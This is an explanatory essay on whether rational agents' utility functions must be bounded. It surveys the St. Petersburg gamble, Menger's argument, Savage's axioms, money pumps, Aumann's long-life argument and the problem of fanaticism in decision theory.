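# Bounded and unbounded utility functions, and the assumptions about probability each one needs

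## What it means for a utility function to be bounded

A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome of a choice. Under the standard rule of decision theory, a rational agent facing uncertain outcomes chooses the option with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A utility function is bounded if all its utilities lie between two fixed limits, and unbounded if they have no upper limit or no lower limit. The dispute over whether a rational agent's utilities must be bounded grew out of a gambling problem that a Swiss mathematician posed in 1713. It matters for any choice in which there is a very small probability of a very large gain or loss.

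### Gambles and utilities

A gamble is an option whose outcome is uncertain, and a list of its possible outcomes and their probabilities describes it completely. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A gamble with a 20% chance of an outcome with utility 10 and an 80% chance of an outcome with utility 0 has an expected utility of 2, so an agent who maximizes expected utility prefers it to a sure outcome with utility 1.5.

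The scores come from the agent's preferences. Suppose someone prefers a house to a car and a car to nothing, and we score getting nothing at 0 and the house at 1. If she is indifferent between the car for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the house and a 70% chance of nothing, the car must score 0.3. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. We could instead score getting nothing at 50 and the house at 60, which would put the car at 53, and every comparison between gambles would come out the same. The ratio between differences in score also stays the same. On both scales, the step from nothing to the car is three tenths of the step from nothing to the house. Temperature works the same way. The gap between 10 and 30 degrees Celsius is twice the gap between 10 and 20, and it remains so in Fahrenheit, but it makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10.

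We can shift and rescale a bounded utility function so that its lower limit is 0 and its upper limit is 1 without changing any preferences. A function with an upper limit of a thousand and one with an upper limit of a trillion may therefore describe the same agent, so the size of a bound has no meaning by itself.

### Value, utility and infinity

We can explain what it means for utility to be bounded by comparing it with value, which is the amount of good in an outcome, such as money, years of life or total welfare, before any utility function is applied. Utility is then a function of value, u(v), and can have a limit even if value has none. For example, if value can be any number from zero upwards, utility could be u(v) = v/(v + k), where k is a fixed positive number. This utility always increases with value but never reaches 1. A utility function can therefore be bounded even when there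 is no best possible outcome.

The number k is the value at which utility reaches half its upper bound, and it strongly affects which gambles the agent accepts. Suppose v is years of happy life and k is 100. A sure 100 years then has a utility of 0.5, and the agent will not give it up for a gamble that offers less than an even chance of something better and otherwise nothing, no matter how many years the prize contains. If k is a trillion instead, the same 100 years has a utility of about one ten-billionth, and the agent will give it up for a chance only slightly better than one in ten billion, provided the prize is large enough. Both functions run from 0 to 1, so whether a bound is "high" or "low" is really a question about the size of k.

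Unbounded utility is also different from infinite utility. The scores of an unbounded utility function are all finite, just as every whole number is finite even though there is no largest one. Infinite scores cause a separate problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998) describes someone who assigns infinite value to heaven and learns that each good deed adds one percentage point to her chance of going there. One per cent of infinity is infinity, so a single good deed has the same expected utility as the hundred that would make heaven certain. Even when every score is finite, though, a gamble can have infinite expected utility, and the dispute began with gambles of this kind.

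### The St. Petersburg gamble

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in a letter of 9 September 1713, collected in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In his version, a player throws a die until a six appears, winning one coin if it appears on the first throw and twice as much for each further throw needed. Montmort replied that the problem was not difficult, but Bernoulli showed him that calculating the expectation could give an absurd result. If the first throw is not a six, every later prize is twice what it would be in a new game, so the expectation x should satisfy x = (1 + 10x)/6, which gives minus a quarter of a coin. Bernoulli correctly took this as a sign that the expectation was infinite.

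Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in a letter of 1728. The coin is tossed until it lands heads. The player gets 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. The first possibility contributes ½ × 1 to the expectation, the second ¼ × 2, and the third ⅛ × 4. There are infinitely many possibilities and each contributes half a coin, so if utility is proportional to money, the gamble is worth more than any finite sum. Yet Cramer wrote that no person of good sense would give 20 coins for it.

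He explained that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. In one of two calculations based on this idea, he supposed that sums above 2^24 coins, or 16,777,216, give no more pleasure than that sum itself. The first 24 possibilities then contribute half a coin each and all the rest together contribute one, for a total of 13. Doubling the cap adds only half a coin, so even a cap of about a trillion coins (2^40) would give only 21.

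Cramer admitted that the cap was not quite right, since 100 million coins give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So he also tried letting pleasure grow with the square root of the sum. The expected square root is about 1.71, which is the square root of about 2.9, so the gamble is worth about 2.9 coins. (Later accounts sometimes give 2.9 as the expected utility, but it is an amount of money.) Although the capped function is bounded and the square root is not, both make the gamble worth a small finite sum, so this gamble gives no reason to prefer one kind of function to the other.

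Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli independently reached a similar theory in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954), and the gamble is named after the St. Petersburg journal that published it. He began with a poor man who holds a lottery ticket with equal chances of nothing and 20,000 ducats. He thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. Daniel proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. With Cramér's payoffs, the gamble is then worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, about 3 to someone with ten ducats and about 6 to someone with a thousand. The logarithm is also unbounded, because it eventually passes every level even though it rises ever more slowly.

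Nicolaus liked neither solution. He thought that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they treat a very small probability of winning as zero, whatever the prize, but he conceded that nobody could fix the exact point at which a probability becomes negligible. Cramér replied that he could judge for himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never settle the point at which a probability becomes zero. Much of the modern literature is still divided between those who would limit utilities and those who would change how probabilities are treated.

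A more practical objection is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. If the bank stops the game after some number of tosses, the expectation is finite and rather small. But this objection works only for someone who gives the offer exactly zero probability of being genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, explains that any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite expectation, is still infinite.

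### Menger's faster-growing prizes

The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger saw in 1934 that the solutions of Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli depend on how fast the prizes grow. If utility is the logarithm of money, prizes can grow fast enough for their utility to double with each toss. The older Stanford entry uses prizes of 10^2, 10^4, 10^8 and 10^16 dollars and so on. With logarithms to base 10, their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so each toss again adds one unit to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite.

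The same argument works against any utility function with no upper limit. *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011) quotes a clear statement of it by the economist Kenneth Arrow from 1951. If a utility function has no upper limit, then for every whole number n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2^n. A gamble that gives each of these prizes with probability 1/2^n has infinite expected utility, because each prize adds at least 1 to the sum and there are infinitely many prizes. A function with no lower limit has the same problem with losses. A bounded function avoids the problem because, on a scale from 0 to 1 for example, no prize can have a utility of 2. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded.

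Peters, a physicist and critic of expected value reasoning, argues that the conclusion rests on a mistake. The logarithm is also unbounded below, falling towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. Menger added up the utility of the prizes but left out the cost of the ticket. Someone with logarithmic utility will never pay a price that could leave her with nothing, so the most she will pay is finite, even for Menger's game. Peters therefore considers the paradox solved.

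Peters is right about the ticket. But Varma, in *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities*, points out that one can instead ask which sure reward the player would give up in order to play. Her existing wealth is then not at risk, and she prefers the game to any sum of money. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, defends Menger's proof on the same ground. Peters's objection also depends on the logarithm falling without limit near zero. Cramér's square root does not do this, and with prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on, someone who follows it would give everything she owns for a ticket. Menger's mathematical point stands, but it is less clear what it shows about rationality, since one could also blame the gamble or the rule of maximising expected utility.

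Modern authors usually state the prizes of the St. Petersburg gamble in utility rather than money. The standard version pays 2^n units of utility with probability 1/2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It pays 2 units half the time and no more than 4 units three quarters of the time. Every prize is finite, but the expected utility is greater than any of them.

A utility function can be unbounded even if every utility is finite, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues from the continuity axiom (roughly, that for any three ranked options some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one) that nothing can have infinite utility, and infers that the utility function has to be bounded. This doesn't follow if we consider only single prizes. The inference also needs the premise that gambles with infinitely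 many possible outcomes have utilities. Some sets of axioms do include such gambles, and those axioms force a bound.

### Thin and heavy tails

Menger's construction pairs a utility function with probabilities that suit it badly. Most real uncertainty is described more naturally by a probability distribution than by a series of coin tosses. A distribution spreads a total probability of 1 over all the values that a quantity might take, and the part covering extreme values is its tail. A tail is thin if probability falls very fast there and heavy if it falls slowly, though authors define the boundary differently.

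The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails. It is defined by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures its spread. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails are heavy. It has no standard deviation, so its width is measured by the distance from the centre at which the curve has dropped to half its peak height.

| Distance above the centre, in units of width | Probability of a higher value, normal | Probability of a higher value, Cauchy |
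|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10% |
| 5 | about 1 in 3.5 million | 6.3% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10^23 | 3.2% |

Neither column ever reaches zero, but in the normal column each further step cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last. Far out in the Cauchy distribution, going ten times as far divides the probability by only about ten. The tail of the St. Petersburg gamble shrinks at the same rate, since the chance of winning at least 2^n units is 2/2^n, so doubling the prize halves the chance of winning at least that much.

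The Cauchy distribution has no mean because its tails are so heavy. The values above the centre contribute an infinite positive amount to the average and those below contribute an infinite negative amount, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. The average of a million draws is as widely scattered as a single draw, so it does not settle down as more samples are taken. A gamble with Cauchy tails in utility therefore has no expectation, whereas the expectation of the St. Petersburg gamble can be called infinite. The Pasadena gamble, a coin game that mixes growing wins with growing losses, also has no expectation.

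Whether expected utility is finite therefore depends on both the utility function and the tails of the distribution. If utility is proportional to value, expected utility is finite under a normal distribution but undefined under a Cauchy distribution. Logarithmic utility rises slowly enough that its expectation is finite even for gains with a tail as heavy as Cauchy's, which is why it gives the original St. Petersburg gamble a finite expected utility. But thin tails don't guarantee a finite expectation for every unbounded function. If utility grows like e^(v²), where v is value and e is about 2.718, expected utility can be infinite even under a normal distribution. If utility is bounded between 0 and 1, expected utility also lies between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution.

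That looks like a strong argument for a bound, but its strength depends on three questions. Must a rational agent's utilities be bounded, as Menger thought? Can an agent with bounded utilities do without assumptions about distributions, or does choosing one bounded function over another reintroduce them? And are the models that economists and philosophers call unbounded actually unbounded, given the outcomes and probabilities they allow?

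## The case that utility must be bounded

Menger showed that any utility function with no upper limit gives some gamble an infinite expected utility. This is strange, but anyone who argues that utility must be bounded still has to explain why an agent who accepts the infinite expectation is irrational. The main explanations are that her preferences break axioms any rational agent should obey, that they contradict each other, and that other people can exploit them.

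### Savage's seventh axiom

Leonard Savage gave the best-known axioms that lead to a bound in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), a revised edition of his 1954 book. He began with states, which are the ways the world might turn out, and outcomes, which are what the agent might end up with, without taking any probabilities as given. An option assigns an outcome to every state. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (Wallace 2002) gives the example of crossing a road, where the outcome is being hit if a bus is coming and reaching the other side if there is no bus. Savage laid down seven axioms about preferences between options and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if she gave each event a probability and each outcome a utility, and then maximized expected utility.

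The first six axioms are enough for options with finitely many possible outcomes. The seventh, P7, covers options with infinitely many, and Savage called it a strong form of the sure-thing principle. Under P7, if option f is at least as good as every outcome that option g might give, then f is at least as good as g. Likewise, if f is at most as good as each of those outcomes, then f is at most as good as g. Both rules apply within any event as well as across all states. For example, if someone would rather keep her house than have any one of the prizes in a raffle, she shouldn't swap the house for a ticket. When there are only finitely many outcomes, P7 adds nothing to the other six axioms, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention an additional axiom only for infinite sets of outcomes.

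Savage's system also assumes that every way of assigning outcomes to states is an option, even if no one could ever offer it, and that the agent can rank all of these options.

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a proof in 1970 that Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded. We can see why from two gambles of the St. Petersburg kind. Suppose that utility has no upper limit. Then there are better and better outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Savage's sixth axiom lets us divide the states into events as improbable as we like, so there are also separate events with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Since every assignment of outcomes to states is an option, one option, G, gives the first outcome on the first event, the second on the second, and so on without end.

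G is better than any single outcome. If an outcome has a utility of 1,000, we can change G so that every event after the thousandth gives only the first and smallest prize. By P7, this change can't improve G. The changed option has finitely many outcomes, so the first six axioms apply to it. Its expected utility is over 1,000, because each of the first thousand events contributes at least 1 and the rest together add a little more. The changed option is therefore better than the outcome with a utility of 1,000, and so is G. The same reasoning works for an outcome with a utility of a million or a trillion.

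Now let G+ be the same as G except that it gives a better outcome on the first event. The agent must prefer G+ to G, since G+ is better half the time and never worse. But G is better than any single outcome, including every outcome G+ might give. By P7, G is then at least as good as G+, which is a contradiction. Keeping all the axioms therefore requires utility to have an upper limit. A mirror-image argument shows that it must also have a lower limit.

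Defenders of a bound think we should clearly keep P7 and give up the assumption that utility can be unbounded. P7 is a direct requirement on preferences, and an agent who violates it chooses a gamble over something better than any of the gamble's prizes. It is much harder to say why rationality would require anyone to have unbounded utilities.

Savage had a separate reason for thinking that the utility of money is bounded. If utility were the logarithm of wealth, a man with a million dollars would be indifferent between keeping it and tossing a coin for either ten thousand dollars or a hundred million. Savage found this preposterous, and he thought Cramer had been right to put an upper limit on the utility of cash. He also thought there was a lower limit, because we all accept a slight risk of losing all our wealth every day to avoid more moderate losses. This second point counts against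 the logarithm, which makes total ruin infinitely bad. The coin toss is weaker evidence, because a bounded function can follow the logarithm closely up to a hundred million dollars and level off only after that. A man with that utility function would still be nearly indifferent to the toss.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave open

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the other famous axioms in the 1940s. They took probabilities as given and considered preferences between gambles. The usual modern form has four axioms. The first is that the agent can compare any two gambles. The second is that her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. The third is that mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportions does not change which of the two she prefers. The fourth is continuity, which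 we discussed with infinite scores.

These axioms do not force a bound if every gamble has finitely many possible outcomes. For example, someone who maximizes expected money satisfies every axiom, and her utility function is money itself, which has no upper limit. Her expected winnings are always finite, so she can rank any two gambles, and her ranking is transitive. Mixing both gambles with a third in the same proportion shrinks the gap between their expectations but leaves them in the same order. Her preferences also satisfy continuity. Given prizes of $1, $2 and $1 million, she is indifferent between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 1/999,999 and otherwise $1, because the gamble's expectation is exactly $2. We can find such a probability for any three sums.

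The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, along with Savage's, among those that entail a bound. But its continuity argument excludes only prizes with infinite utility, and a person who maximizes expected money can have unbounded utility without any such prize.

The argument does work if we replace the infinitely good prize with the St. Petersburg gamble. Suppose the agent must rank this gamble too, and thinks it at least as good as the same gamble with its larger prizes removed. The later we start removing prizes, the higher the expected utility of what remains, without limit, so any chance of playing the full gamble, however small, is worth more than two units of utility. No mixture of the gamble with one unit is then exactly as good as two units, and continuity fails. So von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms lead to a bound only if we extend them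 to gambles with infinitely many outcomes and add a principle, such as P7 in Savage's system, that connects the worth of such a gamble to the worth of its outcomes.

### Whether the agent must rank so many options

Critics have therefore concentrated on the range of options. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, traces Savage's bound to an infinite series of separate events that each affect preferences, and to the inclusion of every assignment of outcomes to states. He considers it hardly plausible that anyone has complete preferences over such a vast set. Wallace reports a related objection by the philosopher James Joyce. If one of the states is that the Earth is destroyed, Savage's agent has to rank options that attach a harmless outcome to that state, and it is hard to see what such an outcome could be.

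The essay *Utility need not be bounded* accepts that Fishburn's theorem follows from the axioms but concludes that the axioms are at fault. It follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes's maxim that when infinities cause trouble, one should go back to the limiting process that produced them. Some revised axioms allow unbounded utility functions, including those in Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993).

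Defenders of a bound reply that an option which looks physically impossible usually just has a very low probability. We might be wrong about physics, and a theory of rational choice should tell us what to do if we are. They can also point out that the contradiction uses only G, G+ and some shortened versions of G from Savage's enormous set of options. Removing absurd options, such as a harmless destruction of the Earth, therefore doesn't save unbounded utility. A critic has to remove every gamble of the St. Petersburg kind, and needs a reason for doing so other than avoiding the contradiction.

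### A gamble that is better than itself

The contradiction also follows from much weaker assumptions than Savage's. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a short proof that three conditions cannot all be true. He did not assume that the agent has a utility function, that she can compare every pair of gambles, or even that her preferences are transitive.

The first condition is antisymmetry, which means that the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A. The second condition expresses unbounded utility in terms of preferences. There is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, so the agent prefers a 50% chance of the next prize, and otherwise nothing, to getting the current one for certain. She also prefers a 50% chance of the first prize, and otherwise nothing, to nothing. The third condition is dominance. If we replace every possible result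 of a gamble with something the agent prefers, she prefers the new gamble to the old one, even if there are infinitely many results and the replacements are themselves gambles.

Now consider a gamble with the probabilities below, and replace each result as the last column shows.

| Result | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ½ | Even chance of nothing or the first prize |
| First prize | ¼ | Even chance of nothing or the second prize |
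| Second prize | ⅛ | Even chance of nothing or the third prize |
| Third prize | 1/16 | Even chance of nothing or the fourth prize |
| and so on | | |

The agent prefers each replacement to the result it replaces, by the second condition, so by dominance she prefers the new gamble to the old one. But the new gamble gives every result the same probability as the old one did. The first prize can come only from the first row, so its probability is half of ½, or ¼. The second prize can come only from the second row, so its probability is half of ¼, or ⅛. The third has probability 1/16, and so on. The probability of nothing is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 and so on, which adds up to ½. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

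If utility is bounded, the proof fails at the second condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, no prize can be more than twice as good as one with a utility of ½ or more.

One can escape the proof by giving up dominance and treating all infinitely good gambles as equal or as impossible to compare. But an agent whose expectation is already infinite then no longer cares about receiving an extra dollar in every possible case. Christiano found this unsatisfying, and he gave a stronger argument for agents who think that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a gamble offers +1 unit with probability ½, −3 with probability ¼, +9 with probability ⅛, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the results from the start, the first pair contributes ½ − ¾ = −¼, the second contributes 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and every later pair is also negative. We can therefore treat the gamble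 as a mixture of small gambles that are each worse than nothing.

But we can also set the first result aside and pair up the rest. The first result contributes +½. The next pair contributes −¾ + 9/8, or +⅜, and the pair after that contributes +27/32. Now every part is better than nothing. To get a contradiction, we need only the principle that a mixture of gambles all worse than some fixed outcome is itself worse than that outcome, and that a mixture of gambles all better than it is itself better. This principle is harder to give up than full dominance, because it doesn't require the agent to compare one infinite gamble with another.

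Christiano did not claim to have proved that anyone's utilities are bounded. He thought the easiest course is to drop unbounded utilities, but noted that a theorem may not determine what someone cares about. He suggested that someone committed to unbounded utilities could stop ranking probability distributions altogether and find another way to describe preferences under uncertainty. He also said that practical questions, rather than impossibility proofs, first turned him against unbounded utilities. When he tried to work out the value of speeding up technological progress, or how bad an AI takeover would be, with utility proportional to population size, he found no reasonable way to get coherent answers.

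### Equal probabilities and unequal worth

Both of Christiano's arguments assume that two gambles are equivalent if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2009 that this assumption also conflicts with unbounded utility, even though it seems harmless and is part of the usual idea of expected utility.

A version of their argument uses two fair coins. We toss the first until it lands heads and call the number of tosses n. We toss the second once. Gamble A yields 2^n units of utility, whatever the second coin shows. Gamble B yields 2^(n+1) if the second coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. Gamble C yields 2 on heads and 2^(n+1) on tails. Each gamble yields 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. They are all St. Petersburg gambles, so it seems the agent should be indifferent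 between them.

Yet however the coins land, one of B and C pays 2^(n+1) and the other pays 2. Together they pay 2^(n+1) + 2, which is 2 units more than twice what A pays. If B and C are each just as good as A, exchanging two copies of A for B and C should make no difference, but it brings a certain gain of 2 units. This could not happen with finite expectations, because the three gambles would have the same average, and B and C together could not average more than two copies of A.

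Seidenfeld and his colleagues assumed that if an agent is indifferent between two gambles, she is also indifferent between their difference and the status quo. Under this assumption, an agent with unbounded utilities sometimes has to rank one gamble above another even though both offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and it's unclear what else she could base the ranking on. Someone could avoid this result by rejecting the assumption.

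### No outcome is worth the gamble

The philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs gave a more general diagnosis in 2021. If utility is unbounded, the St. Petersburg gamble is better than each of its possible results. They infer, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that no particular outcome could be worth exactly as much as the gamble. Any finite prize is worth less. Something worth more than every finite sum of money, such as true love or a priceless work of art, is worth more than the gamble, because it would be foolish to exchange it for a gamble that is sure to pay only a finite sum.

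They objected to preferences of this kind, but not to infinite value as such. These preferences break what they called the countable sure-thing principle. It says that if we divide the possibilities into a list of cases, perhaps an endless one, and someone would prefer A to B in every case, she should prefer A to B now. Someone with these preferences who learned the result of one St. Petersburg gamble would prefer a new gamble to that result, whatever it was. By the principle, she should prefer the second gamble to the first before she learns anything, although the two are exactly alike.

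A defender of unbounded utility could reply by restricting the sure-thing principle to exempt gambles that are better than each of their possible results. Many rules that work for finite collections fail for infinite ones. Russell and Isaacs answered that the usual arguments for the principle don't depend on the number of cases. If someone would make the same choice whatever she learned, it is hard to see why it should matter whether there are a thousand things she might learn or infinitely many. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts the finite principle because of those arguments, but it won't persuade someone who accepts it only because it gives sensible results in ordinary cases.

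### Bets that guarantee a loss

An agent can have odd preferences without being harmed by them, so some defenders of a bound have tried to show that unbounded utilities can harm her. The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that a bookmaker can offer an agent with unbounded utilities a series of bets that are each favourable but together guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utility, outlines his argument. We can illustrate it with a coin tossed until it lands heads. All amounts are in units of utility, and each bet is void unless one of its two conditions is met.

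| Bet | She loses | She wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first heads is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | ¼ |
| 2 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | ⅛ |
| 3 | 10 if it is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 22 if it is on toss 4 | 45 if it is on toss 5 | 1/32 |

Every bet has a positive expected gain, so she accepts it. The bookmaker keeps offering bets forever, with each loss 1 unit larger than the previous win and each win slightly more than double the loss in the same bet. If the first heads comes on toss 1, she loses 1. If it comes on toss 2, she wins 3 from the first bet and loses 4 on the second. If it comes on toss 3, she wins 9 from the second bet and loses 10 on the third. She always ends up 1 unit worse off unless the coin never lands heads, which has probability zero. The bookmaker needs prizes that grow without limit, so he can't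 do this to someone with bounded utilities, who will eventually turn down a bet because no prize is good enough.

However, the guaranteed loss depends on completing an infinite series of bets, which nobody can do. If the series stops after the fourth bet, she holds a package with an expected gain of 15/32, and she was right to accept it. McGee conceded that mortals never face infinitely many choices, but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on that fact. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* agrees with his conclusion but admits that this defence is more poetic than satisfying.

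One reader of the essay compared the argument to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − ... We can group its terms to make the total look infinitely large or infinitely negative, but nobody concludes from this that there must be a largest whole number. The comparison is apt because the total for McGee's bets also depends on how we group the terms. If we add up the expected gains one bet at a time, they come to ½. If we add up all the gains and losses on each possible toss, the result is −1. But a mathematician can leave such a series without a sum, while the agent has to accept or refuse the bets.

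An infinite series of individually sensible choices can also end badly when utility is bounded, so a bad ending need not result from the lack of a bound. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that improves every day, by enough to make waiting another day worthwhile. His wine lover always waits and never drinks it. The wine's utility could be ½ on the first day, ⅔ on the second, ¾ on the third and so on, never reaching 1, and he would still never drink it.

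*The Ruin of Homo Oeconomicus*, by the philosopher Jan-Willem van der Rijt (2006), discusses Pollock's example and gives a version of the argument in which the Devil is the bookmaker. With probability 99.9% the Devil multiplies a man's wealth by 100, and with probability 0.1% the man loses everything. If that is not attractive enough, the Devil raises the multiplier until it is. He then keeps making such offers. The man has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand. If he never stops, he is certain to be ruined. Van der Rijt proves that the Devil can always find another acceptable offer if and only if utility is unbounded. The man's expected utility can stay finite throughout, only slightly above its starting level.

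If utility is bounded, ruin is no longer certain, but it can still be very likely. Suppose that ruin has a utility of 0, the upper limit is 1, and the man starts at 0.001. The Devil can make offers that are only just acceptable, each raising the man's utility by about 0.1 per cent if he wins. If he keeps winning, he will play about 6,900 rounds before no prize is good enough to tempt him. His chance of lasting that long is about one in a thousand.

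### Trading a prize for another gamble

A money pump avoids the need for an infinite series. Suppose someone with unbounded utilities owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble. She plays and wins a finite prize. A trader then offers her a new ticket for the same gamble in exchange for her prize and a fee worth 100 units of utility. The new ticket has infinite expected utility even after the fee, so she accepts, as she would have whatever she had won. She now holds a ticket exactly like her original one but is 100 units worse off, and the trader can repeat the trade as soon as she learns the new result.

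If she foresees this, she has reason to pay someone not to tell her what she has won. Russell and Isaacs discuss the same fault in people with these preferences, who choose plans that are certain to turn out worse than other available plans and pay to avoid free information.

If she decides in advance to keep whatever she wins, and sticks to it, the trader gets nothing. People do better in other cases too if they can bind themselves. In Derek Parfit's example, a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he believes that she will pay him once they reach town. By then she has no selfish reason to pay, so she needs to be someone who keeps her word. If that does not show that the hitchhiker's goals are irrational, it is not obvious why the money pump should show that unbounded utilities are.

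Precommitment blocks the pump, but when the trader arrives, the agent still expects to gain infinitely much by breaking her resolution, and her decision theory requires her to break it. To keep it, she needs a further rule for when to ignore expected utility, which an agent with bounded utilities doesn't need in this case. The problem remains even though no real trader could pay out on a St. Petersburg ticket, because any chance that the offer is genuine gives it an infinite expectation.

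### A long and happy life

The mathematician Robert Aumann gave an argument in 1977 that requires neither infinite gambles nor a series of trades. Suppose someone can look forward to a long and happy life. If her utilities have no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, there is an outcome so good that she would give up that life for a gamble that gives her the outcome with that probability and otherwise kills her at once. For example, if immediate death has utility 0 and the long and happy life has utility 1, she would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of any outcome with utility above a billion. Aumann thought no sensible person would accept such an exchange, whatever the prize.

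Aumann thought of the prizes as experiences rather than quantities of goods, so the world's limited supply of things to enjoy doesn't show that no prize could be that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which he mentioned entering a monastery, climbing a mountain and doing research that might have spectacular results. Such experiences have no obvious maximum, so any limit has to come from how much the person cares about them.

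*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports finding such a limit by introspection. When its author imagines a perfect world and tries to improve it further, each change seems to matter less than the one before. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would never have this experience, because each additional paper clip would be as good as the last. A reader objected that the feeling may come from people getting used to good things, which would make it a fact about human psychology and no guide to how good a life could be.

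Aumann's argument is in one way the most persuasive, because it involves a single choice between a certainty and a gamble with two outcomes. But a bound alone doesn't rule out the exchange he describes. Someone with the bounded utility function v/(v + k), where k is a trillion, would also give up 100 happy years for a tiny chance of more. If that is irrational, then so are many bounded utility functions, and a reasonable one has to level off at lifespans not vastly longer than ours.

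## The case that utility should be unbounded

Aumann's gambler stakes her own life, and there may well be a limit to how much she can care about her own fate. The case for unbounded utility usually starts from other people's lives. Suppose a rescue team has saved a thousand strangers and can save one more. The last stranger has as much to lose as the first did, and it is hard to see why the thousand earlier rescues should change how good it is to save him. If each life saved adds the same amount of good, there is no limit to how much good saving more lives can do.

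A bounded utility function can't give every additional life saved the same weight. If utility is v/(v + k), where v is the number of lives saved and k is a billion, saving one more person after nine billion rescues adds only a hundredth as much utility as saving the first. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, helping n people by a given amount improves the world n times as much as helping one. Views that give priority to the badly off, or that also value equality, don't automatically imply a limit on value either.

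Even so, someone could agree that the value of lives has no limit and still use a bounded utility function to choose between gambles, out of great caution. An argument for unbounded utility therefore has to cover gambles as well as value, and gambles raise a problem for it. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares a charity that will certainly save one person with another that has one chance in 10^26 of saving 10^27 people. The second charity saves ten people in expectation, so someone who maximizes the expected number of lives saved must prefer it, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

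Philosophers call this attitude fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, however large, and any chance, however tiny, there is some finite good so great that that chance of getting it is better than the sure good. Someone who maximizes expected utility is fanatical exactly when their utility has no upper limit, because only then is there always a prize good enough to make up for its low probability, as in Aumann's example. Anyone who defends unbounded utility therefore has to defend fanaticism too.

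### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a story in which each step seems reasonable. A dying woman receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise nothing. She accepts. He then offers her ten times as many years at 99.9% of her current probability, and he keeps making offers of this kind.

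| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks good, and turning down ten times as much life because of such a small extra risk seems timid. But if she accepts all 50,000 trades, she gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

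The problem doesn't depend on these numbers. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, however strictly we define "slight", there are some cases where no increase in the size of a prize makes up for a slight drop in its probability. If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always find a larger prize that makes up for the next small drop, and finitely many small drops will take the probability from 100% to any level above zero. If betterness is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. So every theory must be timid, accept fanaticism or give up transitivity. They find all three hard to believe and do not choose between them.

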